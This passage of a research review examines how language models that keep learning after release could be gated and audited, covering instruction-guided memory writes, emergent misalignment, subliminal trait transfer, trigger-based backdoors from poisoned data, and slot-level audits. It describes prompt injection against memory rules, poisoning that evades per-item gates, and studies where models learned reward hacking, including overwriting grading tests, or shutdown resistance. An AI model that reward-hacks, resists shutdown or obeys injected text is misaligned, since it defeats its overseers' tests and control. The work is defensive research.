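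For longer runs, Bennett and colleagues added a store from *M+* (2025), an extension of MemoryLLM. The store keeps the vectors that drop out of the pool and brings back those that best match a question. A combined score for learning and ignoring fell from about 94 for the latest conversation to 73 for one stored 300 conversations earlier, still higher than the scores of the other methods tested.

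### Writing filtered notes instead

Bennett and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, in which a language model applies the instruction and saves the result as text. The model marks each fact in the document as keep, drop or refuse, and copies the permitted facts into a note. The system then discards the document and the instruction. When the model answers questions, it receives only notes.

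| | Fact accuracy (%) | Selectivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 95.8 | 77.4 |
| Filtered notes | 70.0 | 84.7 |

The notes did better at keeping unwanted facts out, probably because a fact missing from the note can't influence an answer. For a facts-only rule, keeping unwanted facts out matters more than learning every permitted fact.

Their lower accuracy is harder to interpret. While improving the prompt, Bennett and colleagues raised the share of tested facts that reached the notes from 69% to 92%. If the final test was similar, missing facts explain only about 8 of the 30 points lost. The rest would come from how the model found or used the notes, perhaps because it answered from its own knowledge instead of a false statement in them. The system was also only prompted, while GNM was trained on the task, so training the system might close much of the gap. But writing a note took about six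 times as much computation as a GNM write.

A reviewer can also find a forbidden fact in a note and delete it. Memories held in hidden vectors or weights are generally harder to inspect, edit and trace to their sources, according to *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory.

### Does the gain come from writing or reading?

GNM could ignore a fact either by leaving it out of memory or by storing everything and disregarding the fact when answering. Only the first would be much use for a write-time check, since content that stays in memory might affect a later answer.

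Bennett and colleagues trained another copy with the same data, settings and random seed, but blocked the training signal from passing through the step that writes to memory. This copy could learn to read its memory better but got no direct training in what to store. On both benchmarks, it lost most of the improvement over the original MemoryLLM, mainly on the measures of selectivity. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from learning what to store.

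They then looked at the stored vectors. They made 200 documents that each contained one fact to learn and one to ignore, and measured at every layer which of the two the new memory resembled more:

```
d         = (h_learn − h_ignore) / |h_learn − h_ignore|
alignment = m · d

h_learn, h_ignore = hidden vectors for the two facts
m                 = average of the new memory vectors
```

In GNM, the alignment became positive in the middle layers and grew in later ones, so the memory favoured the wanted fact. The copy without write training showed no preference at any layer.

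Bennett and colleagues also replaced one layer of GNM at a time with the same layer from that copy. Replacing any of layers 5 to 14 reduced selectivity but had little effect on accuracy. They suggest that these layers interpret the instruction and that layers 15 to 31 then store the matching content. The swaps support the first part of this explanation better than the second, which rests mainly on the alignment scores.

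Positive alignment also doesn't prove that the unwanted fact is absent. Suppose the wanted fact corresponds to the vector (1, 0), the unwanted one to (0, 1), and the average memory is (0.9, 0.3). The alignment is about 0.42, but the memory still contains some of the unwanted fact, which another prompt might bring out. This matters most for private information, where a developer needs to know that nobody can recover the content.

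### The same memory can hold behaviour

The results on formats and refusals are less reassuring for a facts-only policy. One format instruction changed how the model wrote its later answers on every subject, so it counts as a disposition in the sense used here, although a harmless one. The refusals applied only to facts in a particular document. In both cases, the model's behaviour changed although its weights stayed fixed.

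*Memory Inception* (2026) describes a method that turns a written reminder into vectors, which selected attention layers read alongside the prompt. Its tests include steering a model's personality. As with Safin-1's trained memory states, a developer can't assume that a memory designed for facts will hold only facts.

Bennett and colleagues tested part of a facts-only rule, because many of their instructions were to learn a document's facts and ignore its format. But the format score counts only cases in which the model should have used a format, so it doesn't show how often the model picked up a format it had been told to ignore. No test document mixed advice, flattery or orders with the facts.

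### Could a memory layer follow such instructions?

Applying the training method directly to memory layers would take far more memory and computation than it does for a GNM. A GNM write takes one pass through the model, so the training signal can easily run back through it. A write to a memory layer is itself a series of training steps, and the signal would have to run back through all of them.

An easier option is to have a model write a filtered note, which then goes through the write-time gate like any other text. The notes baseline may therefore be more useful to a memory-layer developer than GNM.

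Instructions can also limit what a model learns in ordinary fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a prompt during training that asks for an unwanted trait, then leaving the prompt out when people use the model. The model then shows less of the trait, probably because the prompt reduces the pressure to adopt the trait in general. Some of the trait can remain, and models trained this way on data that causes emergent misalignment still gave rare misaligned answers.

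*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) comes closer to controlling writes to actual weights. It divides a LoRA adapter on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters into 32 columns and assigns each family of related facts to two of them. When the model answers a question, it uses only the matching pair. A small separate network determines whether to store a fact, how many training steps to use and how quickly the fact should fade. Each column shrinks over time by a factor of exp(−days/τ). After 30 days, about 30% of a stored change remains if τ is 25 days, and nearly all of it remains if τ is 20,000 days.

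On very short-lived facts, the system gave the right answer 44% of the time. A right answer meant recalling the fact while it was valid and answering "Unknown" afterwards. Storing every fact with equal strength gave the right answer at most 26% of the time. Writes that fade would also be a useful safeguard in a memory layer, because a harmful change that passed the gate would weaken on its own.

Because facts share columns, a later, temporary fact can shorten the life of a permanent one. The system recalled only 34% of long-lived facts that were still valid. The network also follows a fixed, learned policy and can't take instructions in plain language. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh assume that something else has already chosen what counts as a memory, so their system would not separate facts from orders.

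### Who writes the instruction?

In the main tests, the researchers supplied all the instructions, and the model had no reason to doubt them. In a deployed system, whoever controls the instructions controls what the model learns. An employee could ask the model to learn a supplier's payment rules, and a model that follows instructions well would learn them.

Bennett and colleagues also tried doing without explicit instructions. In one test, the user only explained why they were sharing something, for example to get better holiday suggestions later. In another, a separate language model read the conversation and wrote the instruction itself. These are GNM's results when it stored each conversation on its own:

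| Source of the instruction | Wanted preferences used (%) | Ignored preferences leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers, stated directly | 94.8 | 4.6 |
| The user's reason for sharing | 87.9 | 12.4 |
| Another model, from the conversation | 92.7 | 8.2 |

The instruction written by the other model recovered most of the lost accuracy but still allowed more leaks than the researchers' own instruction. It also depended on a prompt that specified the form of a good instruction. With a more general prompt, the other model tended to write that GNM should remember everything, and performance got worse.

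Letting a model infer what it should store is convenient for a personal assistant but risky when the model is supposed to store only facts, because the text being checked then helps to set the rule. For example, a supplier could end an email by saying it is sharing these details so that future invoices go through without delay, and a helpful model might conclude that it should learn to approve the invoices. Developers should therefore fix the main instruction and allow users, at most, to narrow it.

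Some recent designs for text memory tie this kind of authority to the source. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels each claim with what it binds, how much its source may establish and whom that authority covers. Under this scheme, a supplier's email could establish the supplier's address but not the company's payment policy. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends checking authority before a write, because filtering a later prompt can't undo what is already stored. It also warns that these schemes assume the record of the source is reliable. A memory of hidden vectors would need to keep this record separately, because the vectors don't show where they came from.

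### Nobody has tried to defeat the instruction

The documents in these experiments were lists of facts and scripted conversations, and none tried to override the learning instruction. Real documents might. For example, a web page could tell the model to ignore the earlier rule and remember the whole page. GNM receives the instruction and the document as one text, separated by markers, and processes both with the same network. It could mistake part of the document for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. A separate classifier could make the same mistake, but it would produce a decision that a person could review.

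The long-term store may also be vulnerable to attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to exploit indexing, because it determines which future questions retrieve a stored entry. In the M+ setup, someone could write a document whose vectors match many common questions, so the store would return it often.

A useful test would plant orders among permitted facts, word them in many ways and check the model's behaviour in later conversations. Some orders should imitate the markers or claim to come from the developer. Others should be split across several documents that each look harmless, because the existing memory is an input to every new write. The test should also try to extract facts the model was told to ignore, since a low leak rate on ordinary questions doesn't show how much a determined attacker could recover.

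## Can vetted facts still change how a model behaves?

Fine-tuning on harmless or even true material can change a model's dispositions. Researchers have shown this with old bird names, lists of numbers and faithful paraphrases of neutral sentences. A strict facts-only gate would reject much of the data known to cause such changes, because that data consists of bad advice, flawed code or false claims. In the data it would admit, each item looks fine on its own, and the effect comes from the whole set or from the model that wrote the text. These experiments trained ordinary networks, mostly with LoRA, and nobody appears to have repeated any of them on a memory layer.

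### Data that a strict gate would reject

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws, in the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. A facts-only gate would have kept this data out, because code makes no factual claims.

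False facts, which text filters mostly miss, are a harder test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used LoRA to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent news events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred. Many models that learned a false outcome became misaligned, while those that learned the true outcome stayed at the base rate.

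The experiment does not show what happens when a true fact contradicts something the model learned earlier. The team used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to measure how strongly each model still represented the old fact as true after training. Models that asserted the new fact while still representing the old one as true were the most misaligned. Across the facts, the correlation between this conflict and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. If the conflict causes the misalignment, a correct update could cause it too, for example when a country moves its capital or doctors reverse a guideline. The true outcomes in the experiment could not show this because the model already accepted them, and the team did not test events from after the model's training data ends. A gate would admit such updates, since they are the main reason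 to let a model keep learning.

In 11 of the 12 cases, describing a coherent world in which the false fact was true did less harm than merely asserting the fact. A developer could apply this to true updates by writing paraphrases that explain when and why something changed. After writing the update to memory, the developer could check whether the model represents the new fact as true, as well as whether it repeats the fact.

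### Harmless facts that suggest a persona

The example of the dictator's favourite soup and composer comes from a second 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, on odd generalisation from narrow data. The model learned 90 such answers as if they were about itself. Qureshi is right that a safety audit would have passed them, but a strict facts-only gate might have rejected them, because a language model has no favourite soup and so no trusted source could confirm the answer. A gate could therefore reject every claim the model would learn about itself, unless the developer wrote it.

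In another experiment in the same paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model took on a 19th-century persona in answers on other subjects. These names are harder to exclude because each has a real source, so a gate that only requires a source would admit them. If the gate also checked whether each name is current, it would reject the names or rewrite them as dated statements about what Audubon called the birds. Nobody appears to have tested whether a date in the text prevents the persona.

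*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) has the data closest to vetted facts. The study used LoRA to train 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on human-written chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The highest-voted answers, most of which a gate would admit, caused broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted ones did. One possible explanation is that the models forgot some of their earlier safety training, and sparse memory fine-tuning should reduce that kind of forgetting.

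Such side effects are easy to find by searching. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Many look like normal training data, but each makes a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The team tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% had the intended effect on all five. Because the team selected the datasets for their side effects, the collection can't be used to estimate how common such effects are among unselected documents. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when the team trained again.

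Data can still change a model's behavior by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A strict gate would probably have rejected that dataset because it consists of procedures, and it would reject many of the 6,575 datasets because they contain advice and conversation. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

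### Reports about AI and its users

Facts about AI systems need special care because a model may treat them as a description of itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this with invented articles about Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of articles described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other as never doing it, but neither set contained an example of the behaviour.

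In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the same question from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly or well. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, both in situations that the documents covered and in situations that they did not.

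| Documents added | Measure | Without them (%) | With them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude often hacks rewards | Reward hacking, large internal model | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude never hacks rewards | The same | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| AI systems behave badly | Misaligned choices, covered situations | 45 | 51 |
| | Misaligned choices, other situations | 40 | 40 |
| AI systems behave well | Misaligned choices, covered situations | 45 | 9 |
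| | Misaligned choices, other situations | 40 | 6 |

The bad examples had a fairly small effect in both studies. In Tice and colleagues' models the effect did not spread to new situations, and one of Hu and colleagues' models did not become worse. Both teams also used far more text about AI misconduct than a company is likely to write into a memory layer; Hu and colleagues, for example, used about 150 million tokens.

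In Hu and colleagues' experiment, realistic safety training afterwards removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, including the model's attempts to overwrite the tests that graded its code. A model that learns after release gets this training only if the developer schedules it.

Reports about people who use AI can have larger effects. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on matched sets of about 12,000 invented articles. The sets described the same tasks but attributed different motives to most users. A model trained on articles about exploitative users inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a simulation, placing one such model with four others led all 15 groups to exhaust a shared resource. The models' stated beliefs about users began to shift when the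 invented articles made up only 1% of the training tokens.

A check against sources would reject invented articles like these. But newspapers and AI companies publish many accurate reports of fraud committed with AI, and a gate would admit each one. An assistant for a security team might learn hundreds of them and almost nothing about ordinary users, which would give it a wrong overall picture even though every statement was true. No experiment has tested whether a one-sided selection of true reports has the same effect as the invented articles. If it does, a gate that checks only single claims could not prevent it.

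### Traits that pass through the wording

A model can also pick up a trait from another model by training on text it wrote, even if the text never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. Student models trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, but a facts-only gate would block lists of random numbers.

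A fact check would not reject the data in a later experiment. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave a teacher model 1,000 plain sentences, such as one about how microscopes work, and asked for faithful paraphrases. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model as the teacher (GPT-4.1 nano), on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points more than it did in a student with a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles and 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as strong when every sentence insulted dolphins.

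This matters for memory layers because sparse memory fine-tuning depends on many paraphrases of each fact. A gate could verify every paraphrase and still let through the habits of the model that wrote them. The experiment covered only animal preferences, so it is uncertain whether a habit such as flattery would pass as easily.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, the network both started from. Later work mostly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends subliminal learning to skills. A student's letter-counting score rose 16.8 points after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from a different model family did not improve.

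However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between small models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 points among those runs. Between two different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points among them. A shared base therefore makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not necessary.

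It would therefore be safer for the developer to paraphrase with a fixed model from another family that never learns from deployment. If the deployed model wrote its own study material, any trait it had picked up could enter each new write. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through several generations of students and found that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student. The developer can also test the fixed model directly for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, instead of looking for traces of them in its text.

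### What a gate misses when it judges items one at a time

A continual learner may receive its facts over months, and a gate that checks each one separately can't detect what they imply together. Suppose the chance that a set of personal details describes a certain notorious person starts at one in a million, and each detail is three times as likely to be true of that person as of anyone else. After one detail, the chance is still only about three in a million. If the details are independent, 13 of them raise it to about 61%, and 17 to about 99%. A model that has learned all the details could recognise the person, even though it was reasonable for the gate to approve each one.

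The same can happen without an attacker. A sales team might submit dozens of accurate recall notices for competitors' products and none for its own. The model could then learn to steer customers away from competitors, even though no notice contains an instruction to do so.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a more surprising problem. One might expect harmless data to dilute a small amount of bad data. In their experiments, harmless data instead made the bad data work. The result was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in most cases the name Michael. These are their results for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained with LoRA:

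| "Poisoned" data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone (%) | With clean data added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a teacher told to answer in German | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Bird names no longer in use | 19th-century persona | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Answers that exploit a grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |

The clean data closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked both the trigger and the behaviour. In the bird experiment, for example, the clean data consisted of names from the same book that are still in use. A facts-only gate would admit those names and might also admit the outdated ones, but it would reject the data in the other two rows. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

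Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together. Training then mostly links the behaviour to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, which does not come up in normal conversation. The clean data show the same task without the behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the trigger instead. They describe this with a simple regression model:

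```
L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c) )

L   = share of the trait the student shows when it sees the trigger
n_p = number of poisoned examples
n_c = number of clean examples
q   = similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1
a   = resistance to linking the trait to the task
c   = resistance to linking the trait to the trigger
```

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 1,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.37, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

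A write-time gate could therefore miss poisoned data even if it includes a trial run. A developer could train a copy of the model on a suspicious batch, find no change and accept the batch. Harmless writes on the same subject could later supply the missing contrast. But Clarke and colleagues mixed all the data in one training run, and nobody appears to have tested whether the effect occurs when the clean data arrive afterwards. The effect also required a minimum amount of poisoned data, about 500 examples in the German experiment.

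### When the effects are weak

Emergent misalignment spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal vectors to measure how far test questions were from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant questions drew less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as program code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

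This suggests that facts written in a plain, uniform format that differs from how users talk to the assistant would have weaker side effects, but the model may also be less able to use them in conversation. The result also means testers can start with questions close to the new material.

*An Emergent Mirage* adds that some results depend on superficial properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A quick failure or recovery in one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of a different dataset.

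### Defences that consider the whole set

A developer can address the problem of checking writes one at a time by holding accepted writes in a queue and judging them together, perhaps once a day. The check should sort them by source, subject and the people they mention, and include related writes from earlier months. A language model can do some of this checking. In a test by Ye and colleagues, 21 machine learning researchers read datasets and chose a side effect that each was likely to cause from a list of eight. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

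That comparison somewhat overstates the language model's ability, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. It picked the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. The model's guesses are useful as a warning but too unreliable to be the only check. Automatic searches for subliminal signals have a similar weakness, since many existing methods work only if the trait is known in advance, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

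Trial training would be a stronger check. The developer would write the whole queue to a copy of the model, together with related material from earlier writes, and compare the copy's behaviour with that of the released model. Clarke and colleagues' results show that the test prompts need to include names, templates and other features that distinguish one source from another, because a backdoor could otherwise stay hidden. Trial training would delay the model's learning of a new fact by up to a day.

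Rewriting everything in neutral words removes commands, praise and first-person statements, and it can give all sources the same format. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source, and their German backdoor disappeared in all nine settings in which they removed the names. But a developer can't remove the name from a fact about a customer without losing the fact. Gisler and colleagues showed that neutral wording does nothing against traits in the paraphrasing model.

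Developers could also mix in examples of good behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than documents about badly behaved AI increased them, and that the benefit survived later training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could repeat a small amount of character training, which teaches a model stable values, each day before the updated model goes back into use. To allow this, a facts-only rule would need an explicit exception for the developer's own material.

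Such training may change what a model says more than what it does. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to hack rewards would not become misaligned more broadly. The models described reward hacking more favourably but still became strongly misaligned. An instruction during the later training that made the hacking acceptable did prevent this. A developer would therefore have to test whether the added examples protect the model against the particular data it later learns.

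Limiting the size of updates is the least selective defence. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Gentler training reduced unwanted changes on other subjects, but mainly because the model learned less of the intended behaviour. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment grew as models fitted the narrow data better, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent this. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, training only the later layers gave a better trade-off for unsafe behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that constraining a model's internal vectors during training can prevent broad misalignment, but with some loss of ability.

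### Would a memory layer behave differently?

It is unknown whether these effects carry over from LoRA and full fine-tuning to memory layers. Writes to slots are more local than LoRA updates, so the effects may well be weaker, especially for a persona that shows up on every subject. A backdoor tied to a customer's name seems easier to store, because the name could lead the model to read the changed slots.

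The choice of optimizer could matter too. Lin and colleagues got the least forgetting with plain SGD. When Clarke and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with SGD instead of AdamW, their student never learned the German backdoor. In the bird experiment, training with SGD did pass on the old-fashioned persona, but the persona no longer depended on the name. But Tang and colleagues did produce subliminal learning with SGD, both with LoRA and when they trained every weight, by using a much higher learning rate than AdamW needs. Lin and colleagues also used very high learning rates with SGD, so their choice of optimizer may not prevent subliminal learning.

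Teaching models the bird names would be a good first experiment, because the data are public and the resulting persona is harmless. A researcher could train a memory-layer model, and an ordinary model using LoRA, until both knew the names equally well, and then count how often each gave old-fashioned answers on other subjects. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with the modern names added, first in the same batches and then in later ones, to test whether harmless facts added gradually can activate an earlier write.

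## How can written slots be inspected and removed to test for changed behaviour?

A gate can only predict what a write will do, but the developer can test the result afterwards. This is easier with a memory layer than with an ordinary network, because sparse memory fine-tuning changes only a known set of slot values. The developer can restore the old values and see whether a behaviour goes away. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of this kind on a memory-layer model, but researchers have tried most of its parts on other networks and on agents that keep their memories as text.

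### An audit of one write

The audit could have six steps:

1. Log the source document, the exact training text, the time, and the old and new value of every slot that changed.
2. Run the model on a large, varied set of texts and list those for which it reads the changed slots.
3. Project the changes in value onto the vocabulary, to see which words they make more likely.
4. Give the same test prompts to the model as it was before the write and as it is after it.
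5. If a behaviour has changed, restore the old values of some or all of the slots and test again.
6. Repeat the fifth step with slots unrelated to the write, as a control.

The log takes up little space. With the settings of Lin and colleagues and 500 slots per write, the old values it stores would take up as much space as the table only after about 2,000 writes. The developer should build each entry by comparing the whole table before and after the write, because the training mask does not record every change.

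For the second step, a simple score can rank the texts:

```
exposure(text) = sum of s_i × |Δv_i| over all tokens and all changed slots i

s_i   = weight that slot i receives at a token
|Δv_i| = size of the change in the slot's value
```

After a write about refunds, texts about refunds should have the highest exposure scores. If medical questions also score highly, the developer should test medical behaviour too. A model with one memory layer processes a text with zero exposure exactly as it did before the write. The model also reads slots as it generates an answer, so the score should cover answers as well as prompts.

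### Reading a change as words

The third step uses the fact that a memory layer adds up its slots. For a given input, one changed slot alters the layer's output by:

```
c_i = s_i × ( Δv_i ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁) )ᵀ W₂
word scores = U · c_i

U = the matrix with which the model turns its last internal vector
    into one score per word
```

Suppose the change in value is (0, 3), the slot's weight is 1, the gate is (0.2, 0.9), and W₂ leaves the vector unchanged. The output then changes by (0, 2.7). If the row of U for "expired" is (0.2, 1), its score rises by 2.7. If the row for "days" is (1, 0.1), its score rises by only 0.27. The write seems to push the model towards "expired" on this input. Since the gate depends on the input, the developer should repeat the calculation for real inputs from the second step.

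This method, known as the Logit Lens, treats an internal vector as if it came from the last layer. The full version also applies the model's final normalisation. In Lin and colleagues' model, ten more blocks process the memory layer's output and may turn it into something else, so the words are clues to follow up with a test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called Needle, which uses vocabulary projections to find vectors that hold a concept in feed-forward layers, then disrupts them to check their effect.

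Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the best evidence that fine-tuning leaves readable changes in a model. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or number lists from a model that favours cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words with the Logit Lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records what the model predicts next. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it answered unrelated questions.

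Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope words were relevant to the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The team gave these clues to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had been taught. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad purpose, and higher grades required details.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more (% of models) | Grade of 4 or more (% of models) |
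|---|---|---|
| Internal clues, no prompts of its own | 82 | 24 |
| Internal clues and 5 prompts | 91 | 30 |
| No internal clues, 50 prompts | 39 | 1 |

Investigators did much better with the clues and no prompts than with fifty prompts and no clues, so an audit that only questions the model would miss a lot of information. But the traces appear because the training is narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated web text, no investigator averaged more than 2, although the models still learned the false facts to some degree. Someone could do the same to hide the purpose of a set of documents.

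To audit a memory layer, the developer should compare the two versions of the model on the texts with the highest exposure. Random web text would be a poor choice because TF-IDF picks slots that the model seldom reads for such text, so the average difference could be close to zero even after a harmful write. The high-exposure texts might show clear traces, since each write trains on many versions of a single fact, but nobody has tested this.

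### Restoring, zeroing and controls

Zeroing a slot removes what it held before the write as well as what the write added. If a slot held (4, 0) before a write and (4, 3) after it, restoring the old value removes only the 3. Zeroing also removes the 4, which the model may have needed before the write. If an ability then gets worse, the developer can't tell whether losing the 3 or losing the 4 caused it.

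*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes a similar distinction for attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Zeroing a head removes both its average output and the part that varies with the input, while replacing its output with an average removes only the varying part. The paper uses zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens without the head. Zeroing a group of slots can similarly test, for example, whether a model still refuses harmful requests without them. Restoring the slots' values from before a write is a better way to find out what that write did.

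Restoring every changed slot right after a write gives back the earlier model exactly, since nothing else has changed. Repeating the earlier test should then produce the same answers, apart from randomness in how the model picks words. If it doesn't, the log is probably incomplete. The developer learns more by restoring only some of the slots, or by restoring them after other writes have followed.

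Restoring some of a model's original weights can show how much of a change in behaviour depends on the new ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports such a test on ordinary weights rather than memory slots. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 98% of a set of leaked mathematics problems, up from 78%. Putting the original feed-forward weights back into three layers lowered the score to 86%, so the new weights in those layers accounted for 12 of the 20 points gained. A developer could divide the slots changed by a write into groups and restore each group separately to measure its effect, though the separate effects may not sum to the total.

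The control is necessary because changing any 500 slots could disturb the model. Suppose the model has started to flatter users, and it stops when the developer restores the slots changed by a write about refunds to their earlier values. In a separate test, the developer should restore a similar number of slots changed by an unrelated write from the same week. If the flattery stops in that test too, the write about refunds is not the specific cause.

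The control slots have to be comparable to the written ones. Most slots picked at random from a table of a million would hardly be read during the test, so changing them would have little or no effect, and the written slots would seem more important than they are. Better controls are slots that the model reads about as often as the written ones during the test and whose values changed by a similar amount.

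Minder and colleagues faced the same problem when testing whether their traces affected the models' predictions. Random directions were too weak a control, so they used differences between internal vectors that the original model had produced. Replacing the trace with the original model's activity worsened predictions of the training data in all three models, and by much more than the controls did. In two models it also improved predictions of ordinary text. In the third, even the controls did some damage, so the team could not isolate the effect on ordinary text.

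The tests also need control texts, because a removal that damages the model more broadly can otherwise look successful. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) describes removing the parameters that had contributed most to memorised passages in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Removing about 0.02% of the parameters stopped the model from reciting almost all of the passages, with little damage to its predictions of control text. But removing parameters from the input embeddings, which represent single tokens, made the model worse at predicting the control text as well as the memorised passages.

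*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) froze an agent's text memory partway through a series of tasks, then compared the full memory with a copy missing one entry. The comparison used only later tasks, with five paired runs for each entry. A developer could test a write to a memory layer in the same way, using requests that arrive after it, so that the test does not simply repeat the material the model has just learned.

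### How many test prompts the audit needs

A write that makes bad answers slightly more common is hard to detect. If the developer gives separate sets of prompts to the two versions, the number needed for each version is approximately:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p(1 − p) + r(1 − r) ) / (r − p)²

p = share of bad answers before the write
r = share of bad answers after the write
```

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a harmless write triggers a false alarm 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

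| Bad answers before (%) | Bad answers after (%) | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 280 |
| 1 | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 1 | 1.5 | about 7,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | about 23,500 |

These figures are for a single behaviour. If the developer tests ten independent behaviours at the 5% level, a harmless write has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. Testing each at 0.5% reduces this chance to about 5% but raises the number of prompts needed from 2,300 to about 3,900.

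Two changes to the test can reduce the number of prompts needed. The first is to give both versions of the model the same prompts and switch off random word choice, so that each version has one fixed answer to each prompt. Suppose the write turns 1% of the answers from good to bad and improves none. Six changed answers, all for the worse, would be significant at the 5% level, and about 800 prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least six.

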